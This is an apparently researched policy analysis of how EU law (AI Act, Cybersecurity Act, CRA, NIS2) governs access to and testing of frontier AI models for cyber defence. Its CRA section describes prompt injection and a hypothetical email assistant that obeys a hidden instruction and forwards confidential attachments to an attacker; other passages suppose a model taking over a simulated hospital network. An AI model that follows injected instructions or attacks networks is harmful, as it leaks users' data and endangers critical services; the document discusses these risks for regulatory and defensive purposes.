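In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2019 Act. ENISA would issue early alerts about threats and incidents, provide more help with software flaws, and work with Europol and national response teams to support companies hit by ransomware. It would also run a single entry point for reporting incidents. The proposal would also speed up certification and let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical supply chains.

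These changes would give ENISA more practical work with AI models, but not a right to demand access to them. The Commission wrote the proposal before the dispute over Mythos began. Parliament and the Council could add such a right during negotiations, although it would overlap with the Commission's power under the AI Act. Companies would probably also object to two EU bodies making separate demands for the same model. The 2019 Act continues to govern the agency until both institutions adopt the proposal.

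### Whether this was the AI Act at work

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the power to demand access to models to the Commission. The Next Web instead credited Article 55, which contains only providers' duties, with giving regulators the ability to examine models. It called ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create.

The dates also count against this interpretation. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and OpenAI made its first offer even earlier. When ENISA obtained access, Regnier attributed it to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a legal request. The Commission's later requests to the two companies were for information, not access.

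The Act may still have helped the Commission negotiate. In May Regnier said that once the enforcement powers started, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Sioli reminded Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction. A company that expects a binding request in August has a reason to reach a voluntary agreement first, on terms it can influence. The Commission has not said whether this pressure made a difference, and Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA's access became public.

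A binding request for Mythos 5 could also have led to a legal dispute. Model providers' duties apply to models on the EU market, and companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model's launch. Anthropic could have argued that a model it supplied only to selected partners, perhaps all American after 30 June, was not on that market. The Commission's best response might have been to point to Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model with more restrictions. If that is right, the Commission could have argued that the underlying model was already on sale. The German Marshall Fund calls Fable 5 a smaller and less powerful sibling, which would weaken that argument.

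Article 92 also would not have solved the problem of the American order, because the Commission cannot cancel another government's export controls. If the order had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have had to either refuse access and risk an EU fine or grant it and break American law.

### Whether ENISA may share its findings with the AI Office

The Next Web pointed out in September that it was unclear what would happen if ENISA's tests uncovered a serious problem. For example, ENISA might find that Mythos 5, despite its safeguards, will take over a simulated hospital network when asked. The makers of the hospital's software would need to know which flaws the model used. The AI Office would want to know that the safeguards failed, because Anthropic has a duty to reduce the risk of such attacks.

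Article 78 of the AI Act does not settle the question. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information they obtain in that work, including trade secrets and source code. ENISA's tests are voluntary and defensive, so they probably fall outside this article unless the Commission has appointed the agency as an evaluator. Once the AI Office received the results, the article would limit what it could disclose, but the Office could still use them to supervise Anthropic.

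Under Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Act, ENISA may not disclose information to third parties if someone has made a reasoned request to keep it confidential. Anthropic could make such a request about its model. It is debatable whether the Commission would count as a third party, since it appoints two members of ENISA's management board but is a separate institution.

ENISA's agreement with the provider could matter more than either law. Techzine reported in June that Anthropic has let Glasswing partners share their findings with outsiders, including regulators, since May. If ENISA has the same terms, it can tell the AI Office about the hospital test. But ENISA negotiated for months over its own access, and its terms could be stricter or more generous. No comparable information about OpenAI's terms is public.

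Even if ENISA had permission to pass test results to the AI Office, doing so routinely might lead companies to offer it less capable versions of their models or none at all, and ENISA has no power to demand access. Keeping a serious safety failure from the AI Office would be worse, because no other EU authority can order the provider to correct it. ENISA could reduce this conflict by agreeing with each provider in advance which kinds of failure it will report.

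The AI Office may not need ENISA's test results. If ENISA can at least tell the Office that the safeguards deserve attention, the Office can use Article 91 to ask Anthropic for the company's own tests of them. Anthropic could not refuse by citing its agreement with ENISA.

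## The July 2026 plan for testing and sharing powerful models

ENISA obtained Mythos 5 through months of negotiation, and it may have to negotiate again for each new model. On 7 July 2026, while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5, the Commission adopted its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2026) 577). In this non-binding paper, the Commission says what it intends to do and asks others to help.

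The European Commission's plan has nine actions, which roughly divide the work among the authorities. The AI Office judges whether providers control the risks of their models, with help from outside evaluators. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, help European organisations use models for defence. Member states make sure that power companies, hospitals and other critical operators prepare for attacks. ENISA takes part in six of the nine actions and leads or co-leads three, including a pilot campaign to repair important open-source software. The plan gives the agency no extra staff or money.

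### Compliance evaluation and defensive testing

The Commission distinguishes compliance evaluations from defensive testing. In a compliance evaluation, testers assess the model's risks and check whether its provider's safeguards work. The AI Office can use the results to judge whether the provider meets its duties under the AI Act. In defensive testing, a bank or public authority checks whether a model can do a particular security task, such as scanning for flaws, repairing them or responding to an intruder.

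The Commission makes this distinction mostly in footnotes. In one, it argues that defensive testing "requires different skills and resources" because its purpose is different, but it does not describe the skills.

Suppose an electricity company tests a model on a copy of its control network. The model reports 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 50 are real. The company may decide that the model is a poor tool, because its engineers would have to check 950 false alarms. The AI Office could find the same result worrying, because an attacker can have the model try all 1,000 automatically and loses little when 950 attempts fail.

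To make the first judgement, the company needs people who know how a control room works and whether an automatic repair might cut off the power. The AI Office needs people who can bring out a model's full capabilities, attack its safeguards and estimate how the results would apply to real networks. It also needs experts in risks unrelated to networks, such as the misuse of biology. So the Commission is right that an expert in one kind of work may be bad at the other.

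### The three instruments

The plan contains one instrument for compliance evaluation, one for defensive testing and one for getting hold of the models in the first place.

| Instrument | Owner | Users | Legal force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Commission, which will launch a call to set it up | Model providers and the AI Office | None of its own; its evaluations can support a provider's compliance | 2027 |
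| Blueprint for structured access | Commission, in coordination with ENISA | Model providers and the European organisations that want access | Guidance without new duties | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the JRC | Mainly critical operators and public authorities | Voluntary, with shared rules on security and confidentiality | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

By early December 2026 the Commission had not published the Blueprint, and neither ENISA nor the JRC had announced that the platform was open. The deadline for both was the end of the month. The rest of this section therefore describes what the Commission has promised.

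### The evaluation capacity

Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission wants a European alternative that can test models independently, and it insists that the new body cover cybersecurity. It has not said who will run the body or how much it will cost. The Commission also plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators to meet for the purposes of the Code of Practice.

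The new European body's work would reach the AI Office mainly through the Code. The Code's safety chapter normally requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, and to send the AI Office any resulting reports along with their own report on the model. A provider could choose the body for this task. The AI Office would then receive an independent assessment without having to demand access under Article 92.

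The new body will only supply evidence, so a favourable report from it would not bind the AI Office. The Commission specifies that the body will not be a conformity assessment body, the Act's term for an organisation that checks high-risk systems before sale.

The Commission might also want to appoint the body as an expert in an Article 92 evaluation. It would then have to consider the body's recent contracts with providers, which could be numerous if the body regularly tests their models. As more companies use it voluntarily, it may become harder to present it as independent of them in a dispute. The Commission could reduce the problem by paying for the tests itself, but the plan does not settle who pays.

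Another difficulty is getting access to models before their release. The European Commission's press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that advanced models must be evaluated under the AI Act before they go on the EU market. Companies dispute this, and until a court decides, the new body will probably see unreleased models only when their developers agree.

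The start date is also uncertain. The Commission wrote in the press release that it expected the capacity to be operational in 2027, but a factsheet from the European Commission (2026) seems to give 2027 as the year for launching the call. The wording of the plan fits either reading. If the call comes out only in 2027, the first evaluations could slip into 2028. In either case, the AI Office will be without this help for its first year or more of enforcement.

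### The Blueprint for structured access

Structured access means giving a powerful model only to selected users under stated conditions, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Because providers rarely publish their criteria, a European power company may not know whom to ask for access or why a provider refused it.

The Blueprint is meant to tell providers how to open such programmes to Europeans. It should contain criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers, and describe how to identify organisations of each type. For critical operators, an obvious starting point would be the lists of important organisations that member states keep under NIS2. But those lists contain many thousands of names, while Glasswing began with a little over forty organisations. The Commission has not said who will decide which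 operators come first.

The Blueprint will also set security criteria so that the new users do not create undue risk. The plan does not list these criteria, but they would presumably cover how an organisation protects its passwords, which employees may use the model and how quickly it reports a leak. ENISA's talks with Anthropic showed that agreeing on such conditions can take time. If several providers accepted one set of requirements in the Blueprint, a hospital could prepare once instead of negotiating with each company.

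There should also be a mechanism for handling access more quickly. Providers would use it to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations that already have a model would use it to share what they learn. Early notice may be the most useful part, because ENISA could prepare its security arrangements before a release. Sharing will be harder if providers' contracts restrict what users may disclose.

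### If a provider or foreign government withdraws access

The American order against Anthropic in June showed that access to a model can end suddenly. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, the United States also imposed restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later lifted them. The Blueprint is therefore to include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws a model.

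The plan does not specify what these steps are or who would order them. Switching to another American company's model would help if the first company had made the decision, but it might not if the US government had, since the government could restrict both companies, as it did in 2026.

Open-weight models are a better fallback, because a European organisation that has downloaded one can keep running it. In the plan, the Commission urges organisations to start using the open models already available and notes that the gap between them and the leading models is narrowing. It also aims to give defenders computing time at the EU's AI Factories, a network of publicly supported computing centres, so that they can run models on European machines, but the plan sets no deadline for this.

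The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which member states buy access together. Buying together could get them a better price and more reliable terms. It would have less effect on a provider that refuses access for safety reasons, and no effect on an export ban.

### The testing platform

The testing platform is meant to help operators find out, after obtaining a model, whether they can use it safely. It will use cyber ranges, simulated copies of networks where a mistake does not affect real services. ENISA and the JRC will run the platform with other bodies, including Europol and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' networks.

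To save time, the Commission wants to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. It suggests upgrading a platform that the JRC manages. Companies can offer their own test environments and may receive combined results from relevant tests in return, subject to confidentiality rules.

Participants bring their own tools and access keys (the codes that let a program use a provider's model), cover their own costs and are responsible for their own methods. ENISA, in coordination with the JRC, should decide who may use the platform and should combine the results. ENISA will also use what it learns to publish advice for everyone else.

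This arrangement is cheap for the organisers and quick to set up, but it favours organisations that already have access to a good model and staff who can test it. A small water company may have neither, and would then have to rely on ENISA's advice or on getting a key through the Blueprint that it could afford to use. Results could also be hard to combine if each participant chose its own tasks and scoring.

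In October, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two bodies were still building the platform and that it was due by the end of the year. Energy, finance and health were among the sectors that would use it.

### Whether the line between the two kinds of testing holds

The Commission intends the platform mainly for defence, not for evaluating whether models comply with the AI Act. But the evaluation capacity and the platform could both test the same model on a simulated power network, and the AI Office would be interested in both results.

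How far the AI Office could rely on a result from the platform depends on whether the model succeeded. A participant using its own key gets the version of the model that the provider chose to supply, normally with some safeguards switched on. If the model fails to break into the network, a filter may have stopped it or the participant may have used it badly, so the failure is weak evidence that the model is safe. If the model breaks in, it has the ability to do so, and the safeguards did not prevent its use in that setting. The AI Office would still need to know whether the provider had deliberately relaxed the safeguards for a trusted defender.

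Both kinds of work also need the same specialists, who can attack a network and judge what a model did there. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies from several countries. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests of AI agents in cybersecurity. The regulator's staff therefore had some of the skills the platform needs a year before the Commission wrote its footnote. Europe has so few qualified people that ENISA, the JRC and the AI Office could easily try to recruit the same ones.

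The JRC's current work is an even harder case. It is studying American, European and Chinese models, and a Commission spokesperson told Politico that the study covers their abilities, shortcomings and risks, according to Stanciuc. The Commission's footnote assigns risk to compliance evaluation. Another official said that safety and security were not the study's main focus, and nobody has suggested that the JRC is checking whether providers obey the AI Act. But the JRC, like the AI Office, is part of the Commission, so when it finds a dangerous ability, the institution that enforces the Act already has that information.

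ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so it has to pass its findings on. In October it was testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models and already had access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. What it may share about the closed models could depend on its agreements with the companies. It has no comparable access agreement for the open-weight models, so it should be able to warn the AI Office about them freely.

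The separation still has a practical use that the Commission does not mention. Companies already prefer testers without regulatory power, and they may give ENISA and critical operators better access if they trust that an ordinary defensive test will not lead to an enforcement case. An absolute barrier would go too far, because the AI Office might then never hear about a serious failure. The plan requires confidentiality rules for the platform but does not specify their content. These rules would be the natural place to list the findings that participants must report and to keep the rest out of enforcement.

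### The AI Board and the NIS Cooperation Group

Member states discuss the AI Act in the AI Board and cybersecurity in the NIS Cooperation Group, which NIS2 established and which also includes the European Commission and ENISA. The Commission asks governments to use the Cooperation Group to assess how well critical infrastructure is prepared for AI-powered attacks and to work with the AI Board "as appropriate".

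The plan gives most of the practical tasks to the Cooperation Group. The group should revise its guidance on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately so that the manufacturer can repair it before attackers learn of it. It should also help get repairs installed faster, because delays become more dangerous as models find flaws more quickly. The AI Board has no task of its own in the nine actions.

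Each body will often know something the other needs. Suppose the AI Office consults the Board before evaluating a model that seems able to take over industrial control systems. If energy regulators knew, they could tell operators to disconnect old equipment. The Cooperation Group might know that one type of controller is common in Europe and rarely updated, which would help the AI Office decide what to test. The plan does not require joint meetings, a shared list of risks or a procedure for passing on confidential warnings. Cooperation between the two bodies is also not one of the nine actions, so nobody is responsible for it and it has no deadline.

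Coordination between the Board and the Cooperation Group will depend largely on how each government divides responsibility for AI and cybersecurity. In Italy, the cybersecurity agency is also the contact point for the AI Act, so it can connect the two subjects. Where separate ministries handle them, a country's official on the Board may barely know their colleague in the Cooperation Group. The Commission attends both bodies and could pass information between them, but only if it assigns someone to do so.

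The Commission expects the evaluation capacity to produce early warnings when it identifies a risk, but has also not specified who receives them. The AI Office is an obvious recipient. ENISA and the national incident response teams may need the warnings sooner, because they can help defenders while the AI Office is still assessing the provider.

### Whether voluntary guidance can produce access

The plan drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Bertuzzi described it as mostly recommendations, plus an attempt to negotiate early access from American companies. A provider can ignore the Blueprint without breaking any law, and the Commission confirms in the plan that it creates no new obligations.

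Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan and that the Commission would focus on enforcing existing rules, The Record reported. The Commission called the EU's legal framework "fit to address cybersecurity in the age of emerging tech".

The laws the Commission relies on in the plan deal reasonably well with the risks of models but poorly with access for defenders. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information and access, and NIS2 requires critical operators to manage their security. Article 92 of the AI Act covers evaluations by the Commission and the experts it appoints, but neither it nor any of the other laws entitles a power company to use a model to look for flaws in its own systems.

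The Commission does have some indirect influence. Providers of systemic-risk models must reduce the risk of cyberattacks, and the Code of Practice lists staged release as an example of a suitable measure. A company that gave European defenders a model two months before everyone else could cite that early access when the AI Office examined its safeguards. The Blueprint is supposed to identify such measures, so providers have a reason to follow it.

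But a provider can also reduce the risk by keeping its model out of Europe. This would satisfy a cautious regulator but leave European defenders worse off, especially if attackers got a similar model elsewhere. The EU's strongest argument against withholding a model is the size of the European market, which The Record puts at around 450 million customers. Few companies would give that up for long, but the argument is weaker for a restricted model sold to only a few dozen organisations.

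In the debate on the plan, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe depends on others mainly for infrastructure and has too few companies working at the frontier. Figures on market share and investment support her argument. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from roughly 29% in 2017 to around 15%, according to The Record. The plan mentions €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for defence technology companies, while Meta alone expected to invest about $125 billion in 2026. The Commission estimates that European frontier models would need hundreds of billions of euros, most of which it hopes to raise from private investors. Even if it raises the money, Europe will need access to foreign models for years.

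A binding law on access would have its own problems. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while models change within months. Giving critical operators a right to use restricted models would also force providers to trust many organisations they had not chosen, which would increase the risk of theft. The law would not override an American export ban either. An agreement between governments could do more about such a ban, but the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" framework in June without announcing concrete progress, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026).

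## When a model is part of a product: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Commission's July plan relies on existing laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Whether the CRA's duties for manufacturers cover an AI model depends largely on how the model reaches users.

### What counts as a product

The CRA applies to a "product with digital elements", which Article 3 defines as "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". Components sold separately also count. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), the CRA covers a product only if the manufacturer supplies it on the EU market and its expected use includes a connection to a device or network. Almost any program for an ordinary computer or phone meets the connection condition.

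Remote data processing is computing that happens away from the user's device. It is part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer either designed the software or took responsibility for its design. For example, if owners open a smart lock through the manufacturer's cloud service, that service is part of the lock.

The Commission adopted guidance on these definitions on 27 July 2026. The guidance is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

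| Form of the model | Is it a product under the CRA? | Who is the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to download | Disputed, and mostly exempt if free and open-source | The developer, if the CRA applies |
| Desktop or phone app | Yes, including the servers that run the model for it | The developer |
| Programming interface only | No | None |
| Part of another company's product | The other company's product is; the model may be part of it | The other company |

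### Apps and programming interfaces

Under the final guidance, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application reached only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product. The ChatGPT phone app is therefore a product, while the ChatGPT website is not one in its own right. Because the app cannot answer questions without OpenAI's servers, which run OpenAI's own model, OpenAI must secure that processing as part of the app.

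This duty does not cover the company's whole network, according to recital 11 of the act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The guidance also excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as those it uses to build software and distribute security updates, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The computers on which OpenAI trains its models are therefore probably outside the CRA, even though they hold weights that a thief would want.

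If a company offers its model only through a programming interface, customers get no copy to run on their own computers. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) did not clearly separate this kind of access from downloading, because it described software as available "for download or remote access". The final version is clearer. According to Lewis Silkin, another law firm, remote access alone does not make a program on the provider's servers a product.

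A provider can easily lose this exclusion, for example by also offering a coding assistant that developers install. The assistant is then a product, and the model behind it becomes part of the assistant's remote data processing.

### Downloadable weights and open-source models

It is unclear whether a file of weights is software. The CRA defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". In its March draft, the Commission explained that code can generally mean machine code or source code, both of which are sets of instructions. Its explanation did not mention weights, which are numbers. Recital 17 refers to "software and data", which suggests that the legislators saw a difference between them.

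There are also good arguments for applying the Act to weights. They determine what a program does, much as instructions would, and developers usually publish them with code for running the model. Model files can also carry attacks, and CMS reports that security researchers searching a large repository found around 100 models that ran malicious code when users loaded them. A court could treat the weights and the accompanying code as one product, as the Commission's draft treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers. That would not settle whether the Act covers weights sold alone.

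For many open-weight models the answer would make little difference, because the CRA mostly exempts free and open-source software that its developer does not monetise. Software qualifies only if its developer publishes the source code and lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software. A licence that bars certain companies or uses would probably fail this test. A release without the training code might also fail, if a court considered that code to be the model's source.

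The test for monetisation is also hard to apply. According to Orrick, free software can count as commercial if the developer uses it to make money from other products or services, but a free "community version" that is almost identical to a paid product does not. A developer that gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers could fit either description.

If the release counts as a community version, the company has only the lighter duties of an "open-source software steward". It must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they cannot fine it for breaching these duties.

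### A model inside another company's product

The start-up that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's model is the manufacturer of that app. CMS argues that it makes little legal difference whether such a company uses a commercial programming interface or an open model. The company is the manufacturer either way, but the choice affects which parts of the technology it must secure.

If the start-up packages an open model inside its app, the model becomes a component, which the start-up must check first and whose flaws it must deal with afterwards, even if the CRA does not apply to the model's developer. If the app instead sends questions to OpenAI's standard service, recital 12 excludes that service from the product, because OpenAI designed it outside the start-up's responsibility. The start-up must still assess the risks of relying on the service, but does not have to show that OpenAI's servers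 meet the CRA's requirements. If the start-up commissioned a model from a supplier, it would probably be responsible for that model.

A company that changes a product can also become its manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification". CMS considers fine-tuning (further training on selected data) a strong sign of one. The final guidance is more cautious, and under it the answer depends on whether the change alters the product's purpose or creates new security risks, not on the amount of training. A few hours of fine-tuning could therefore bring duties under the CRA, though that is far too little to make the company a model provider under the AI Act.

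### The manufacturer's duties

A manufacturer must first assess the product's security risks and design it to address them. Orrick emphasises that the manufacturer cannot use its own risk tolerance as the standard. If available safeguards are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does.

Annex I, which the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, requires secure default settings and a product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The second requirement is difficult to meet for products built on language models. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Filters and further training make these attacks harder but do not rule them out. The strictest reading of the requirement could keep every AI email assistant off the market. A more workable reading would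 let the manufacturer comply by limiting what an attacker can achieve, for example by having the user approve each message before the assistant sends it.

After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless it expects people to use the product for less time. It must test the product regularly, update the tests as new threats appear and provide security updates. Its duty to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents already applies.

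According to Lewis Silkin, a software maker may stop fixing old versions once users can upgrade for free and without extra costs such as new hardware. This helps companies that depend on AI models, since providers often retire a model within five years. The start-up could move its app to a newer model, but it would have to check whether the change created new risks.

Before selling the product, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Most manufacturers can do the assessment themselves. Stricter procedures apply to products that the CRA lists as important or critical, including browsers, password managers and smart-home assistants. The classification depends on a product's core function, so a browser with an added chatbot stays on the list.

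Harmonised standards should eventually make compliance easier to prove. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and in July 2026 the EU had not yet cited any CRA standard, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The first standard came out on 18 November, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first standard contains general principles for many kinds of product, so it offers little specific help with AI models.

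### How the AI Act's security duties differ

The AI Act has separate cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems and systemic-risk models.

| | CRA, Annex I | AI Act, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Products with digital elements | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who must comply | Manufacturer | System provider | Model provider |
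| Main purpose | Keep attackers from exploiting the product | Keep attackers from changing how the system behaves | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Example of a threat | A flaw in an app lets an intruder into a laptop | Someone plants false training data to distort a ranking of applicants | A thief copies the weights |
| Enforcer | National market surveillance authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office |
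| Duties begin | 11 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Maximum fine, whichever is higher | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |

The AI Act places no model-level cybersecurity duty on providers of models outside the systemic-risk class. If a provider offers such a model only through a programming interface, the CRA doesn't apply either. Any security rules for the service must then come from laws that regulate organisations, such as NIS2, which covers larger cloud computing providers.

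### How one assessment can count for both laws

A product can be subject to both the CRA and Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the CRA, which Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces in part, lets the manufacturer avoid proving its cybersecurity twice. For the recruitment firm's applicant-ranking tool, the process would work as follows:

1. The firm checks that both laws apply. The tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, but it is a CRA product only if recruiters install it. If they use it solely through a browser, the firm must demonstrate compliance with Article 15 directly.
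2. The firm makes sure that the tool meets the CRA's security requirements and that its procedures for handling vulnerabilities do too.
3. In the EU declaration of conformity under the CRA, the firm shows that the tool has the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Recital 77 of the AI Act expects the underlying risk assessment to cover attacks specific to AI, such as planting false training data.
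4. The firm follows the AI Act's conformity procedure, which Jugel describes as the default for products containing AI. For a hiring tool, the firm can carry out this assessment itself.

The tool then counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The firm must still show that the tool meets the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

An exception applies to some important and critical products that need a stricter check under the CRA but only a self-assessment under the AI Act. Network management software that also serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could be such a product. Its manufacturer must use the CRA's procedure for the cybersecurity requirements, so it cannot use Article 12 to avoid an outside check.

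Article 12 does not apply to medical devices or cars, which the CRA excludes because other EU laws cover their cybersecurity. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 begins to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for hiring tools.

Article 12 of the CRA does not apply to general-purpose models as such. It covers products that the AI Act classifies as high-risk systems, and refers only to the requirements of Article 15 of that Act. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the CE marking on a ChatGPT app to prove that it protects the model's weights as Article 55 of the AI Act requires. Even for products that Article 12 covers, compliance with Article 15 does not prove compliance with the CRA.

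*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, warns that this partial alignment leaves room for conflicting interpretations. Supervision is simpler in most cases, because Article 52 of the CRA makes the AI Act's market surveillance authorities responsible for products that are also high-risk AI systems. But the article refers to "designated" authorities, and the AI Office received its powers over certain systems directly from the AI Act rather than by designation. It is therefore unclear who would enforce the CRA if OpenAI sold its own installed hiring tool.

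### A flaw that originates in the model

In 2028, a software company sells offices an installed program that reads incoming email and sends replies. The program uses a systemic-risk model through the model provider's API, and the provider has no apps of its own. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the program follows it, forwarding confidential attachments to the attacker.

A national market surveillance authority investigates under the CRA. It finds that the provider's latest update made the model more likely to obey instructions in quoted text, and that the same attack works on other companies' programs.

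The authority can demand the software company's internal documents and order it to correct the program or withdraw it from the market. The company might add an approval step before the program sends anything. This would protect its own customers, but every other company that uses the model would have to make a similar fix. The authority cannot order the model's provider to change the model, because the provider is not the program's manufacturer and only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for models.

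Neither law contains a dedicated procedure for passing such a case to the AI Office. A request to the Commission under Article 88(2) of the AI Act must serve the authority's tasks under that Act, so an authority enforcing the CRA against an ordinary email program might not qualify. An authority dealing with the hiring tool would be in a stronger position because it would be enforcing both laws.

If a national authority finds that a non-compliant product is also a problem in other countries, the CRA requires the authority to inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can carry out its own evaluation of the product with ENISA's help. This could bring the flaw to the AI Office's attention, but the CRA procedure concerns the email program and does not require the Office to investigate the model.

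The software company has a more direct route, since it can complain to the AI Office as a downstream provider. The CRA also requires manufacturers to report flaws in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, but a model that the program accesses through an outside service may not count as a component.

Even if the case reaches the AI Office, the Office needs grounds to act. The attacker used a hidden instruction and did not steal or alter the model, so the provider probably did not break its duty to secure the model under Article 55(1)(d). The Office could argue that a flaw shared by thousands of programs is a systemic risk, or that the provider broke Article 53 by failing to tell downstream companies about the model's limitations. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the Office could make only the second argument. It could then require better documentation but would have no clear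 basis for ordering a repair.

According to Orrick, the Commission has said it may issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact. It could use the guidance to tell national authorities how to refer such cases, but not to give itself new powers over providers.

If the provider itself sold an email app with the same flaw, it would be a manufacturer under the CRA, and the model's processing would be part of its product. The national authority could order the provider to correct the app, and retraining the model might be the most practical way to comply. The AI Office's sole authority over such apps applies only under the AI Act, so it would not prevent an order under the CRA. A national authority could therefore cause a change to a model that only the Commission supervises under the AI Act, and neither law specifically requires the authority to consult the AI Office first.

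## Critical operators and banks that depend on models: NIS2 and DORA

The CRA sets rules for products, while NIS2 and DORA set rules for organisations that depend on them. Financial firms follow DORA's stricter rules in place of the matching parts of NIS2. Neither law has duties specific to AI models, so a power company or bank has to manage a model's risks much as it would those of a payroll program or a rented server.

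### What NIS2 requires of an operator that uses a model

Suppose an electricity grid operator uses a model to sort alarms from its substations. Article 21 of NIS2 requires the operator to protect the networks and systems it uses, through measures such as backups, incident handling and supply-chain security. The operator therefore has to plan for the model giving wrong answers, going offline or following an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the alarm data. It could keep its old sorting rules as a fallback and prevent the model from switching equipment on or off by itself.

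The supply-chain duty mainly concerns direct suppliers. If the operator buys access to a model from Anthropic, it must consider Anthropic's particular weaknesses and the quality of its security practices. If it buys an alarm tool from a software company that uses Anthropic's model, it has to rely mostly on what that company tells it.

Under Article 20, the operator's management must approve the security measures, oversee them and attend training. Member states must make sure managers can be held liable for breaches. National authorities can inspect the most critical organisations and give them binding instructions, and the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

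In its July plan, the European Commission told member states to consider the risks of advanced AI when they supervise these organisations. It also told operators to expect more frequent attacks and to install security fixes faster. But the plan did not amend NIS2 or DORA (eWeek, *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*, 2026), so each national authority decides how strongly to press these organisations to act.

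Article 22 allows a more uniform approach, in which the NIS Cooperation Group, working with the Commission and ENISA, assesses the risks of a critical technology supply chain for the whole EU. Operators must then take the results into account. If the group assessed AI models, a small water company could use an assessment it could not have carried out itself.

### Whether a developer is itself covered by NIS2

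NIS2 does not list AI developers as a category, so a developer is covered only if it also does something on the list. Cloud computing is the closest fit. The directive defines it as a digital service that lets customers administer a scalable pool of shared computing resources on demand and access it remotely. Under the directive's preamble, cloud computing includes software that customers use over the internet.

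A company that pays OpenAI for each request uses shared computers whose capacity OpenAI can expand with demand, so the API resembles a cloud service. But the customer receives answers and does not control the machines, whereas the preamble describes cloud customers who can obtain server time or storage for themselves. A service that lets customers retrain a model and run their own copy fits the definition better than an ordinary API does.

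The data-centre category probably covers fewer developers. It excludes centres that a company runs for its own purposes, and a developer that rents all its machines from Amazon or Microsoft has no data centre to regulate. A chatbot that searches the web might fall under another category on the list, online search engines. Google is covered either way, because it sells cloud services and runs a search engine.

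Companies in these categories must register with a national authority, so the developer itself decides first whether it is covered. If it is, it must secure the networks and systems it uses to provide its service. A national authority could then order better protection for the servers that hold the model's weights. But the authority could not use NIS2 to make the developer train the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, because the directive deals with the security of the developer's own service.

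### Which country would supervise an American developer

Most organisations answer to the NIS2 authority of the country where they are established. Cloud providers, data-centre providers and search engines answer only to the country of their "main establishment" in the EU, which Article 26 defines in steps:

1. It is the member state where the company mainly takes its decisions on managing cybersecurity risks.
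2. If the company takes those decisions outside the EU, it is the member state where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations.
3. If that does not settle the matter, it is the member state where the company has the most employees.

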